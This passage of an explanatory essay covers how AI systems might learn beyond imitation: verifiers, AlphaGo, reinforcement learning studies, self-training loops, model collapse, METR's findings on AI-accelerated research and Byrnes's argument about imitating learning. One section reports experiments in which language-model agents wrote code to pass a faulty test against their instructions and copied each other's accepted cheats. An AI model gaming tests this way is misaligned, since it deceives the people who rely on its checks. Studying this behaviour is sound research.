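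The system also needs a way to recognise a successful attempt. A test suite can do this for a calendar program, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan. Where a reliable check exists, attempts can be very cheap. In August 2026, OpenAI's internal model Astra produced new results on ten open mathematics problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000 in total.

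### Go with and without human games

A system can also use a check to decide what to learn. The board game Go has a perfect check, because its rules determine who has won.

DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitation. A network learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to choose which continuations to search and to judge them. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

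Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves and played against itself, using search to choose each move. Its network learned to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

That comparison alone doesn't show how much the human games mattered, because the two programs also had different designs. David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind therefore trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network was better at predicting the moves of professional players, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first day of its own training.

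Predicting human Go moves and winning are different objectives. A good predictor has to reproduce common human mistakes, and it isn't rewarded for finding a better move that nobody played. Still, AlphaGo started by learning from human games and went on to beat Lee Sedol. Starting from human games doesn't prevent a system from surpassing people, as long as its later practice and search can override what it copied.

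Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch because every game has a winner, so even two players choosing random moves produce a win to learn from. Random tokens, by contrast, practically never fix a calendar program. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. A coding agent that started from random output would have almost no successes to reinforce, so developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate.

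### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Starting from an imitator may also limit what reinforcement learning can find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The reward was automatic, such as whether the final answer was correct. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

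1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This is the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
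| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but reduced the number of problems it could solve with many attempts. Yue and colleagues also compared an original model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The original solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The result was nearly as one-sided on programming problems, where the trained model solved only one that the original did not.

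Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ways to reason. They attribute this to the model mostly writing what its earlier training makes likely. When it departs from this, it usually writes nonsense and gets no reward, so training favours the familiar approaches. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1's text contained approaches that the original rarely produced.

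Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing its coverage. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% and B in 0.1%. Its average accuracy has risen from 11% to about 45%, but its chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from 99% to 23%. This can happen because correct solutions to B seldom appear during training and so seldom earn rewards. With eight attempts per round, as in Yue and colleagues' experiment, the original model would solve B in only about 15% of rounds, but it would solve A in most of them.

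Counting correct answers over many attempts can reward lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. For six of the hardest AIME problems that the original model had answered correctly, they found at least one sound solution to five. The sample is small, but the results were similar for programming problems, where solutions have to pass a set of tests and are much harder to guess.

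The decline also depended on how the model was trained. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with three of them the trained model did slightly better than the original even at 256 attempts. Using more attempts per problem during training also helped a little. Making the trained model's output as varied as the original's recovered only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its original.

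*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees and argues that curriculum training can go "beyond the base model". A *curriculum* presents tasks in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could help when a model rarely completes the full task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward for finishing. If it first practises the steps separately and gets each right 95% of the time, it completes the task in about 60% of attempts.

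In this example, training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, yet it can now do a task that was out of reach in practice. Whether training adds ability or only improves reliability therefore depends on the length of the task and the number of attempts allowed. With unlimited attempts the distinction disappears because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

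Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent shows the same thing in practice, since it progressed from collecting sticks to finding diamonds through rewards for the intermediate items. Yue and colleagues' problems were short enough for the original model to solve most of them within a few hundred attempts, which left little room for this kind of gain. Their results are good evidence about brief training on short problems with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they don't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general.

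### Sutton's objection and Patel's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection to starting with imitation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about it and later summarized the objection and replied to it in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

According to Patel, Sutton objects that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, whereas an agent needs to predict what will happen if it does something. A model can correctly predict what someone will say even when the statement is false. If most people believe that every fourth year is a leap year, a model that repeats the mistake has predicted them correctly, but an agent that acts on the belief will discover the mistake when its calendar turns out to be wrong. Sutton therefore thinks that imitation lacks a *ground truth*, an outcome in the world that shows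 whether the learner was right.

He also objects that imitation doesn't scale well. A language model trains on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience, and the supply of human data is limited. Even later training by reward uses environments that people built to teach particular skills. Patel illustrates the limits in his summary by saying that a language model trained on data from 1900 couldn't come up with relativity. That is a prediction rather than a result, and debate has not settled it.

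Patel replies that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous. Predicting a token is like an episode of reinforcement learning that lasts one step, with a reward for how well the prediction matches the text. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model chooses one token in situation s and earns 1 if it matches the person's token a*, and 0 otherwise. The expected update from reinforcement learning is

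π(a* | s) ∇ log π(a* | s)

and the update from behavioural cloning is

∇ log π(a* | s)

The cloning update and the expected reinforcement learning update point in the same direction and differ only in size. If the model gives the person's token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the cloning update is 1,000 times as large. Cloning takes the right token directly from the recording, while a reinforcement learner has to produce it by chance before it gets a reward.

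This doesn't answer Sutton's objection by itself, because both updates still reward agreement with a person. Patel accepts that, but he thinks the more useful question is whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards, and he says it obviously does. Reinforcement learning has trained models to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to write whole applications, but it couldn't have done so starting from random output. Borrowing an analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, he compares human data to fossil fuels, which are limited, but civilisation needed them to get from water wheels to solar panels.

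Patel has the better case on whether imitation is a useful start. Baker and colleagues ran almost exactly the relevant comparison in Minecraft, and the agent that began with random actions got almost nowhere with the same rewards as the one that began by imitating people. Sutton's objection is stronger against a system that keeps depending on people. If they have to write every problem and test, they limit what it can learn about, however good its start was. Patel concedes much of this. He expects that a learning method with no human data will eventually outperform those that begin with it, as AlphaZero outperformed AlphaGo, and that even if language models reach general intelligence first, their successors will probably follow Sutton's vision.

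### Open problems solved in 2026

An unsolved mathematics problem is a good test of whether a system has surpassed its demonstrators, because none of them had a solution for it to copy. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Many more results followed in the autumn.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven produced a result. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's Pro service. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous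 open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes how fast this happened. In the middle of 2025, the headline news was that AI systems had matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems. djbinder calls the systems superhuman at finding such solutions, which is hard to dispute after the autumn's results, and suggests that the closest parallel to the mathematicians' shock is what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo.

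Surpassing people at solving problems doesn't necessarily require new methods. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI results were generally either counterexamples, which disprove a statement people had been trying to prove, or new applications of known techniques. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%).

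The second category is harder to dismiss. Roman Sauer gives an example from his own work in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He has several times used a trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of combination with invented facts, whereas here the model did it in research mathematics. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, and remarked that mathematicians themselves tend to apply the same few tricks again and again. By that standard, a new use for a known technique is ordinary mathematical progress. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson goes further and credits all 372 papers with clever new ideas.

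Imitation probably supplied much of the material for these results, including Sauer's trick, but the systems did not rely on imitation alone. Developers now also train leading models extensively by reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof. Complete proofs in Lean, a language for such checking, accompany 42% of OpenAI's results. The systems could also spend hours on each of thousands of problems, which no mathematician could do. People chose the problems, and one person worked with the models on the Riemann hypothesis.

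Nobody has published a comparison that would separate these contributions. Researchers would need to test a model on the same problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts and the same proof checker. If the earlier model solved nearly as many, imitation and repeated attempts would deserve most of the credit. If it solved hardly any, reinforcement learning would have added an ability that mattered in practice, even if the earlier model might have succeeded with unlimited attempts. Outsiders can't easily work this out from OpenAI's release, because it includes the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results.

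## Learning from one's own output and from fellow learners

Once a seed AI is as good as every agent it could watch, it can copy only its own output and that of its equals. Copying this output can improve the AI a lot or make it steadily worse, depending mainly on whether anything checks the output first.

### Imitating one's own best work

Suppose the calendar agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts to repair a certain kind of bug. It makes 100 attempts at each of many such bugs, runs the tests, and trains itself to imitate only the attempts that pass. It will then repair new bugs of this kind more often, although nobody has shown it how.

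Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called a loop of this sort *expert iteration*. They used it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A neural network, the apprentice, picks a move at a glance. The expert is a search program that explores many continuations before it picks one. The algorithm runs:

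1. Let the apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from its games.
2. Have the expert choose a move in each position.
3. Train the apprentice to imitate the expert's choices.
4. Use the new apprentice to guide the expert's search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.
5. Repeat.

As in DAgger, the learner gets advice on situations it reached by itself, but here the adviser improves along with the learner. The final program learned without any human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program. AlphaGo Zero used much the same loop for Go.

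*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applies the idea to language models. In place of a search through moves, the extra computation is written reasoning:

1. Show the model a few examples of written reasoning, then have it reason its way to an answer for every question in a training set.
2. Keep the attempts that end in the correct answer.
3. Where the model was wrong, tell it the answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. Keep the reasoning if it reaches the answer, but delete the hint.
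4. Train the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the newly trained model.

Zelikman and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, using a model with 6 billion parameters. The model scored 36.6% when given only the examples of reasoning, 60.0% after training on the correct answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR, or 68.8% without the hints in step 3. GPT-3, about 30 times as large, scored 73.0% after training on the answers.

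But a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. If a model solves 40% of such questions and guesses at the rest, it gets another 12% right by luck, so nearly a quarter of the attempts it keeps contain bad reasoning.

Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof checker examines every step. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used the loop in almost pure form. Its developers translated 1.64 million mathematics problems into the language Lean and had an existing model attempt them. They trained a new model on the proofs that Lean accepted, had it attempt the problems again, and repeated the process until they had proofs for over 800,000 problems. The final model learned by imitating these proofs, without reinforcement learning. Given 32 attempts per problem, it solved 57.6% of the miniF2F benchmark, compared with 50.0% for the model that supplied the first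 proofs. A successor, which also used reinforcement learning and corrected its own proofs, reached about 90% later in 2025.

People had written the original problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence too, by having a model invent its own exercises. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of the three (program, input or output) from the other two. If it solves an exercise in a share s of its attempts, it earns

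1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

for having invented it. The best exercises are therefore the hardest ones it can still sometimes solve. With no outside problems, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, and on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list the problems that such methods still have: the quality and variety of the invented tasks, and whether skill at them carries over to anything else.

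### Where the new information comes from

It may seem that a system can't learn anything from itself, and without a check this is right. Let π(a) be the probability that the model produces attempt a. If it clones its own attempts without selecting among them, the expected update is

Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σₐ π(a) = ∇ 1 = 0

Each attempt makes itself more likely, but on average these changes cancel out. A verifier upsets the balance. Let v(a) be 1 if attempt a passes and 0 if it fails, and let p be the overall pass rate. Cloning only the attempts that pass moves the model towards

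π′(a) = π(a) v(a) / p

The divergence of π′ from π is −log₂ p bits, where p is the pass rate. It measures how much the selection has added, which is 4.3 bits at a pass rate of 5% and about 10 bits at 1 in 1,000. All of these bits come from the verifier, whose yes-or-no checks each supply at most one bit.

The formula also implies that the loop stops when every attempt passes, because selection then adds nothing, or when none pass, because the model has nothing to clone. The problems therefore have to get harder as the model improves, and the reward in *Absolute Zero* is meant to make them do so.

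Search finds rare successes that the model can then copy. With a pass rate of 5%, a model has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Once it has learned to copy its successes, it may need only two or three attempts for the same kind of problem, and can use the rest on something harder. In Hex, the search also uses the rules, which determine the position after each move and who has won.

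A verifier that makes mistakes does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose that it accepts every correct repair, but also 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted repairs that are correct is then p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that are correct:

| Correct attempts | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

On the hardest problems, the model would mostly imitate mistakes that the verifier accepts, and so would get better at making them. More rounds don't help. If the calendar's tests never include the year 2100, they will accept the every-fourth-year rule each time, and the agent will only use it more consistently.

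### Copying without a check

Cloning unselected output changes nothing on average, but any actual sample differs a little from the average, and these differences add up over many rounds. In the simplest example, we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, using the samples' average as the centre and their average squared distance from that centre as the variance. We then draw 100 samples from the new distribution and repeat.

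The samples' average is always at least as close to the samples as the true centre is, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. For n samples from a distribution with variance σ², its expected value is

(1 − 1/n) σ²

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The median is only about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more variance pull up the average. The centre also wanders, typically ending about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

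Correcting the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but the typical run still loses almost two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds and eventually nearly all of it. In a language model, whatever was rare disappears first. A phrase that occurs in 1 text in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500, and if it is absent, a model that learns only from that sample can't recover it.

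In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real articles less well and produced some very strange text. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture continued as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline *model collapse*.

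In that experiment, each model's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable*, replied that people normally add new data to what they already have. For linear regression, they proved that this makes a very large difference. If E is the error from the first round of fitting, the error after k rounds is

k × E, if new data replaces the old

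at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × E, if new data joins the old

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65, so after 100 rounds the error is 100E in one case and less than 1.65E in the other. Roughly speaking, the batch from round k makes up only 1/k of the data, so its random errors move the fit 1/k as far, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks by a factor of k². Experiments with language models and with models of images and molecules showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since keeping just 10% of the original articles left only minor damage.

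This convincingly answers the claim that training on generated data must end in collapse, but it guarantees only that the model won't get much worse. In the regression example, the generated data never improves on the original data, and training on the growing collection takes more compute each round. A seed AI should keep its human records to protect against drift, but it needs a verifier to improve beyond what it can learn from them.

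### Rogers' paradox

Copying one's equals has a similar problem, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. In his model, some agents learn for themselves and others copy. If the right behaviour is worth 10 and learning it alone takes 4 off that, solo learners always get 6. Copiers avoid the deduction by imitating a random agent from the previous round. The environment changes in 10% of rounds, which makes every behaviour learned earlier worthless.

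If q is the share of copiers and c the chance that a copier has the right behaviour, then

c = 0.9 × [(1 − q) + qc]

because the environment must have stayed the same, and the agent copied must have been either a solo learner or a copier who was right. Solving for c gives 0.9(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q), and copiers earn 10c:

| Share of copiers | A copier earns | A solo learner earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
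| close to 0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly everybody they copy has learned from the environment. Copying therefore spreads, and copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may predate several changes in the environment. Copying stops spreading when 83% of the population copies, because it then does no better than learning alone. The average payoff at that point is 6, the same as if nobody had copied. This is *Rogers' paradox*, in which copying can benefit each agent that takes it up and still leave the population no better off. It may be related to the pattern in the social learning tournament, where the more successful finalists tended to get lower payoffs when everyone used the same strategy.

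The builder of a population of AI agents has an option that evolution lacks, which is to fix the share of copiers at 50% and keep the average of 7.1. Copying selectively works better still. Suppose each agent copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and learns for itself only if it doesn't. If everyone does this, everyone ends each round with the right behaviour, so a copied behaviour fails only when the environment has just changed. The average is then

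10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6

minus the cost of checking. If a check costs more than 0.6, agents that copy without checking earn more and start to spread, but this doesn't bring the paradox back. At a cost of 1, for example, the two kinds settle at about 8.3 each, still well above 6. A cheap check is therefore as valuable to a population as it is to a single learner. The calendar agent's test suite is one, as long as the tests are good.

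Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in 1995 that copying also benefits a population when it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, for instance by giving learners something to improve. A programmer who had to invent the calendar first would never get to fixing its leap years. If each agent starts from the best existing version and adds a small improvement, the population can reach results that no agent could have reached alone.

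### Twenty agents and a bad leader

Agents can also copy too much without any change in the environment. Fontanari (2014), in *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains*, simulated agents working on the puzzle

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

in which each of ten letters stands for a different digit. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign the digits, and only one is right. An agent's score is the distance between the two sides of the sum, and lower is better. At each turn, the agent either swaps the digits of two random letters or, with probability p, copies one letter's digit from the best-scoring agent. It doesn't copy if its own score is already better.

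| Agents | Chance of copying per turn | Average number of turns, all agents together |
|---|---|---|
| any number | 0 | 4.1 million |
| 7 | 0.6 | 150,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | about 200,000 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 29 million |

Seven agents that copied 60% of the time solved the puzzle with roughly a thirtieth of the work that independent agents needed. Twenty agents needed about a twentieth of the work of independent agents when they copied 50% of the time, but seven times as much when they copied 60% of the time.

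Fontanari attributes the failure to agents following a bad leader. With six agents, the leader or its score usually changed every three to five rounds. With 17, both could stay the same for hundreds or even thousands of rounds, while all the other agents kept returning to answers close to a single wrong one. The score is a poor guide to how close an agent is to the solution. For example, swapping the digits of R and B in the correct solution puts the sum off by 392,040, so an agent one move from the answer can score far worse than one with most letters wrong.

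Copying worked better when agents could see fewer peers. When each of 20 agents could copy only one fixed, randomly chosen peer, copying beat independent search up to a probability of about 0.87, compared with 0.57 when every agent could see all the others. Copying less often also helped, and at p = 0.3 the best group size was around 270. This is a toy simulation whose agents have no knowledge of arithmetic, but the danger it shows is plausible for any group that ranks its members by an unreliable score. A larger population of learners should copy less often, or from fewer peers.

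### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents built on language models now routinely read and reuse each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether they also pick up each other's cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

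Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

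Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Those who cheated after seeing it all wrote their own code, so in psychologists' terms they emulated the cheat rather than imitated it.

Agents may copy a cheat because its place in the record suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the label said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Rejecting bad work protects a group much less if others can still read it.

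The habit partly carried over to new work. Agents got a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the test, the figure after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In the smaller teams, however, 82% still cheated after a warning if the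 record already contained an accepted cheat. Nobody cheated on the networks' second problem, so the spread doesn't seem inevitable.

Copying also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another team's experiments an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because they varied one thing at a time. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work, since every task had a test that honest code couldn't pass, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

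None of this changed the agents' parameters, whereas in subliminal learning a student takes on its teacher's traits through training. A seed AI trained to imitate its population's accepted work would combine the two. The cheat would pass the faulty test, other agents would copy it, and the next round of training would make it part of the model.

### How far the loop runs without people

In the loops described so far, people still wrote the training algorithm. In a fully closed loop, AI systems would also do the research that produces their successors. At the end of 2025, Weston and Foerster still described this as a theoretical vision, and argued that people and AI systems working together would progress further and more safely than AI systems alone.

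The best evidence on how much has changed since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

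These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the case for continuing acceleration depends on internal models. Outsiders can't check much of that case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

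If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each contributed half of the old rate of progress and only algorithms have sped up, by a factor of x, then

½x + ½ = 2, so x = 3

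Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, gives a range of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported, but each step relies on a simple model, so the agreement may be partly luck.

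Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Labour alone has apparently doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments. This is evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later.

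Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research in October, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, answers "No", based on early results from a new test.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different kinds of work. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the November update, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially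 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's measurements and found that the doubling time hardly depends on the method, but that the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026).

That error is small compared with the gap between such tasks and everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

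The models do worst where no verifier exists. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task that is part of AI research, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. They are improving here too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

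## Whether the ability to learn can itself be copied

In every self-training loop described so far, a model improves because a human-written program adjusts its parameters, or *weights*. A seed AI would depend less on that program if it could also copy the ability to learn. Suppose the calendar agent had recordings of a thousand programmers, each following one programmer through her first year on an unfamiliar project, by the end of which she knew it thoroughly. To predict these recordings well, a model would have to predict how people improve at their work. It might then be able to improve in the same way at a project of its own.

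Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model trained to imitate a learner wouldn't copy the process by which the learner gains knowledge. Cole Wyeth, whose plan for making AI safe relies on faithful imitations of people, thinks a good enough imitator would. Both accept that a model can copy what a learner knows at a given moment.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes uses "learning" to mean a permanent change in which the learner builds new knowledge on what it learned before and discovers things that nobody showed it. His examples include AlphaZero, which went from random moves to superhuman play, and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. He also imagines sealing a group of brilliant people in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, and expects that they would come out with entirely new sciences. He doubts that language models with fixed weights would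 do the same, however long their context windows.

His argument runs:

1. A deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by reinforcement, starts with random weights and improves over a million steps by changing them.
2. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, trains to predict the program's moves throughout that record. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it choose moves itself.
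3. To go on improving as the deep Q-network would over the next ten million moves, the transformer has to reproduce the effects of weight changes without changing its own weights. It has only its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.
4. An ideal imitator could do this, because it would consider every computable program, including the deep Q-network and its learning rule. Ortega's universal agent is of this kind. Training a transformer only finds the transformer that predicts the moves best, and Byrnes doesn't expect that one to contain another complete learning algorithm.
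5. The only practical way to find out what millions of updates do is therefore to carry them out. A system that does so is running the original learning algorithm, so its progress doesn't come from imitation.

In symbols, the learner's weights θ change at each step by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η g(θₜ, xₜ)

where xₜ is the data used for the update, g is the learning rule and η is the step size. The imitator has fixed weights φ and draws its action from q_φ(a | hₜ), where hₜ is the history so far. If hₜ includes all the data and the starting weights, it determines θₜ, so in principle the imitator could work out θₜ and act on it. Byrnes's objection is practical. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. One pass through 100 layers allows roughly 100 computations that build on each other, however long the history is.

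Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few weight updates, so a model might match what people work out in a minute. He also says he isn't arguing that language models are stupid or that they couldn't become superintelligent.

The argument is convincing for large neural networks, but a million updates don't always need a million steps. Suppose a learner keeps a running average of payoffs:

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − mₙ₋₁)/n

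After a million of these updates, m is the sum of the payoffs divided by a million, which a network can compute largely in parallel. An imitator can skip the intermediate steps whenever the learning rule has a shortcut like this. Nobody knows of one for training a large neural network, where each update depends on all the earlier ones in a complicated way.

### A model that has never seen a matrix

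Byrnes's best-known example is a thought experiment in which a language model trains on text that omits all of linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model then reads a shelf of linear algebra textbooks, without any change to its weights. Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further.

His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. To follow that sentence, a reader needs to know what a matrix is and how it multiplies a vector, and she needs to know much more to see why eigenvectors matter. A student learns these things one after another over weeks, and her brain changes as she does, so matrices are familiar by the time she reaches eigenvectors.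 The model's weights stay the same from page to page, so it has to work out the concepts from scratch each time it produces a token.

Byrnes distinguishes this from following rules mechanically. A model could multiply matrices by following the steps in a textbook, much as a person can execute a computer program by hand without knowing what it is for. He doubts that the model could become fluent enough to invent anything.

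### Notes, practice and retraining

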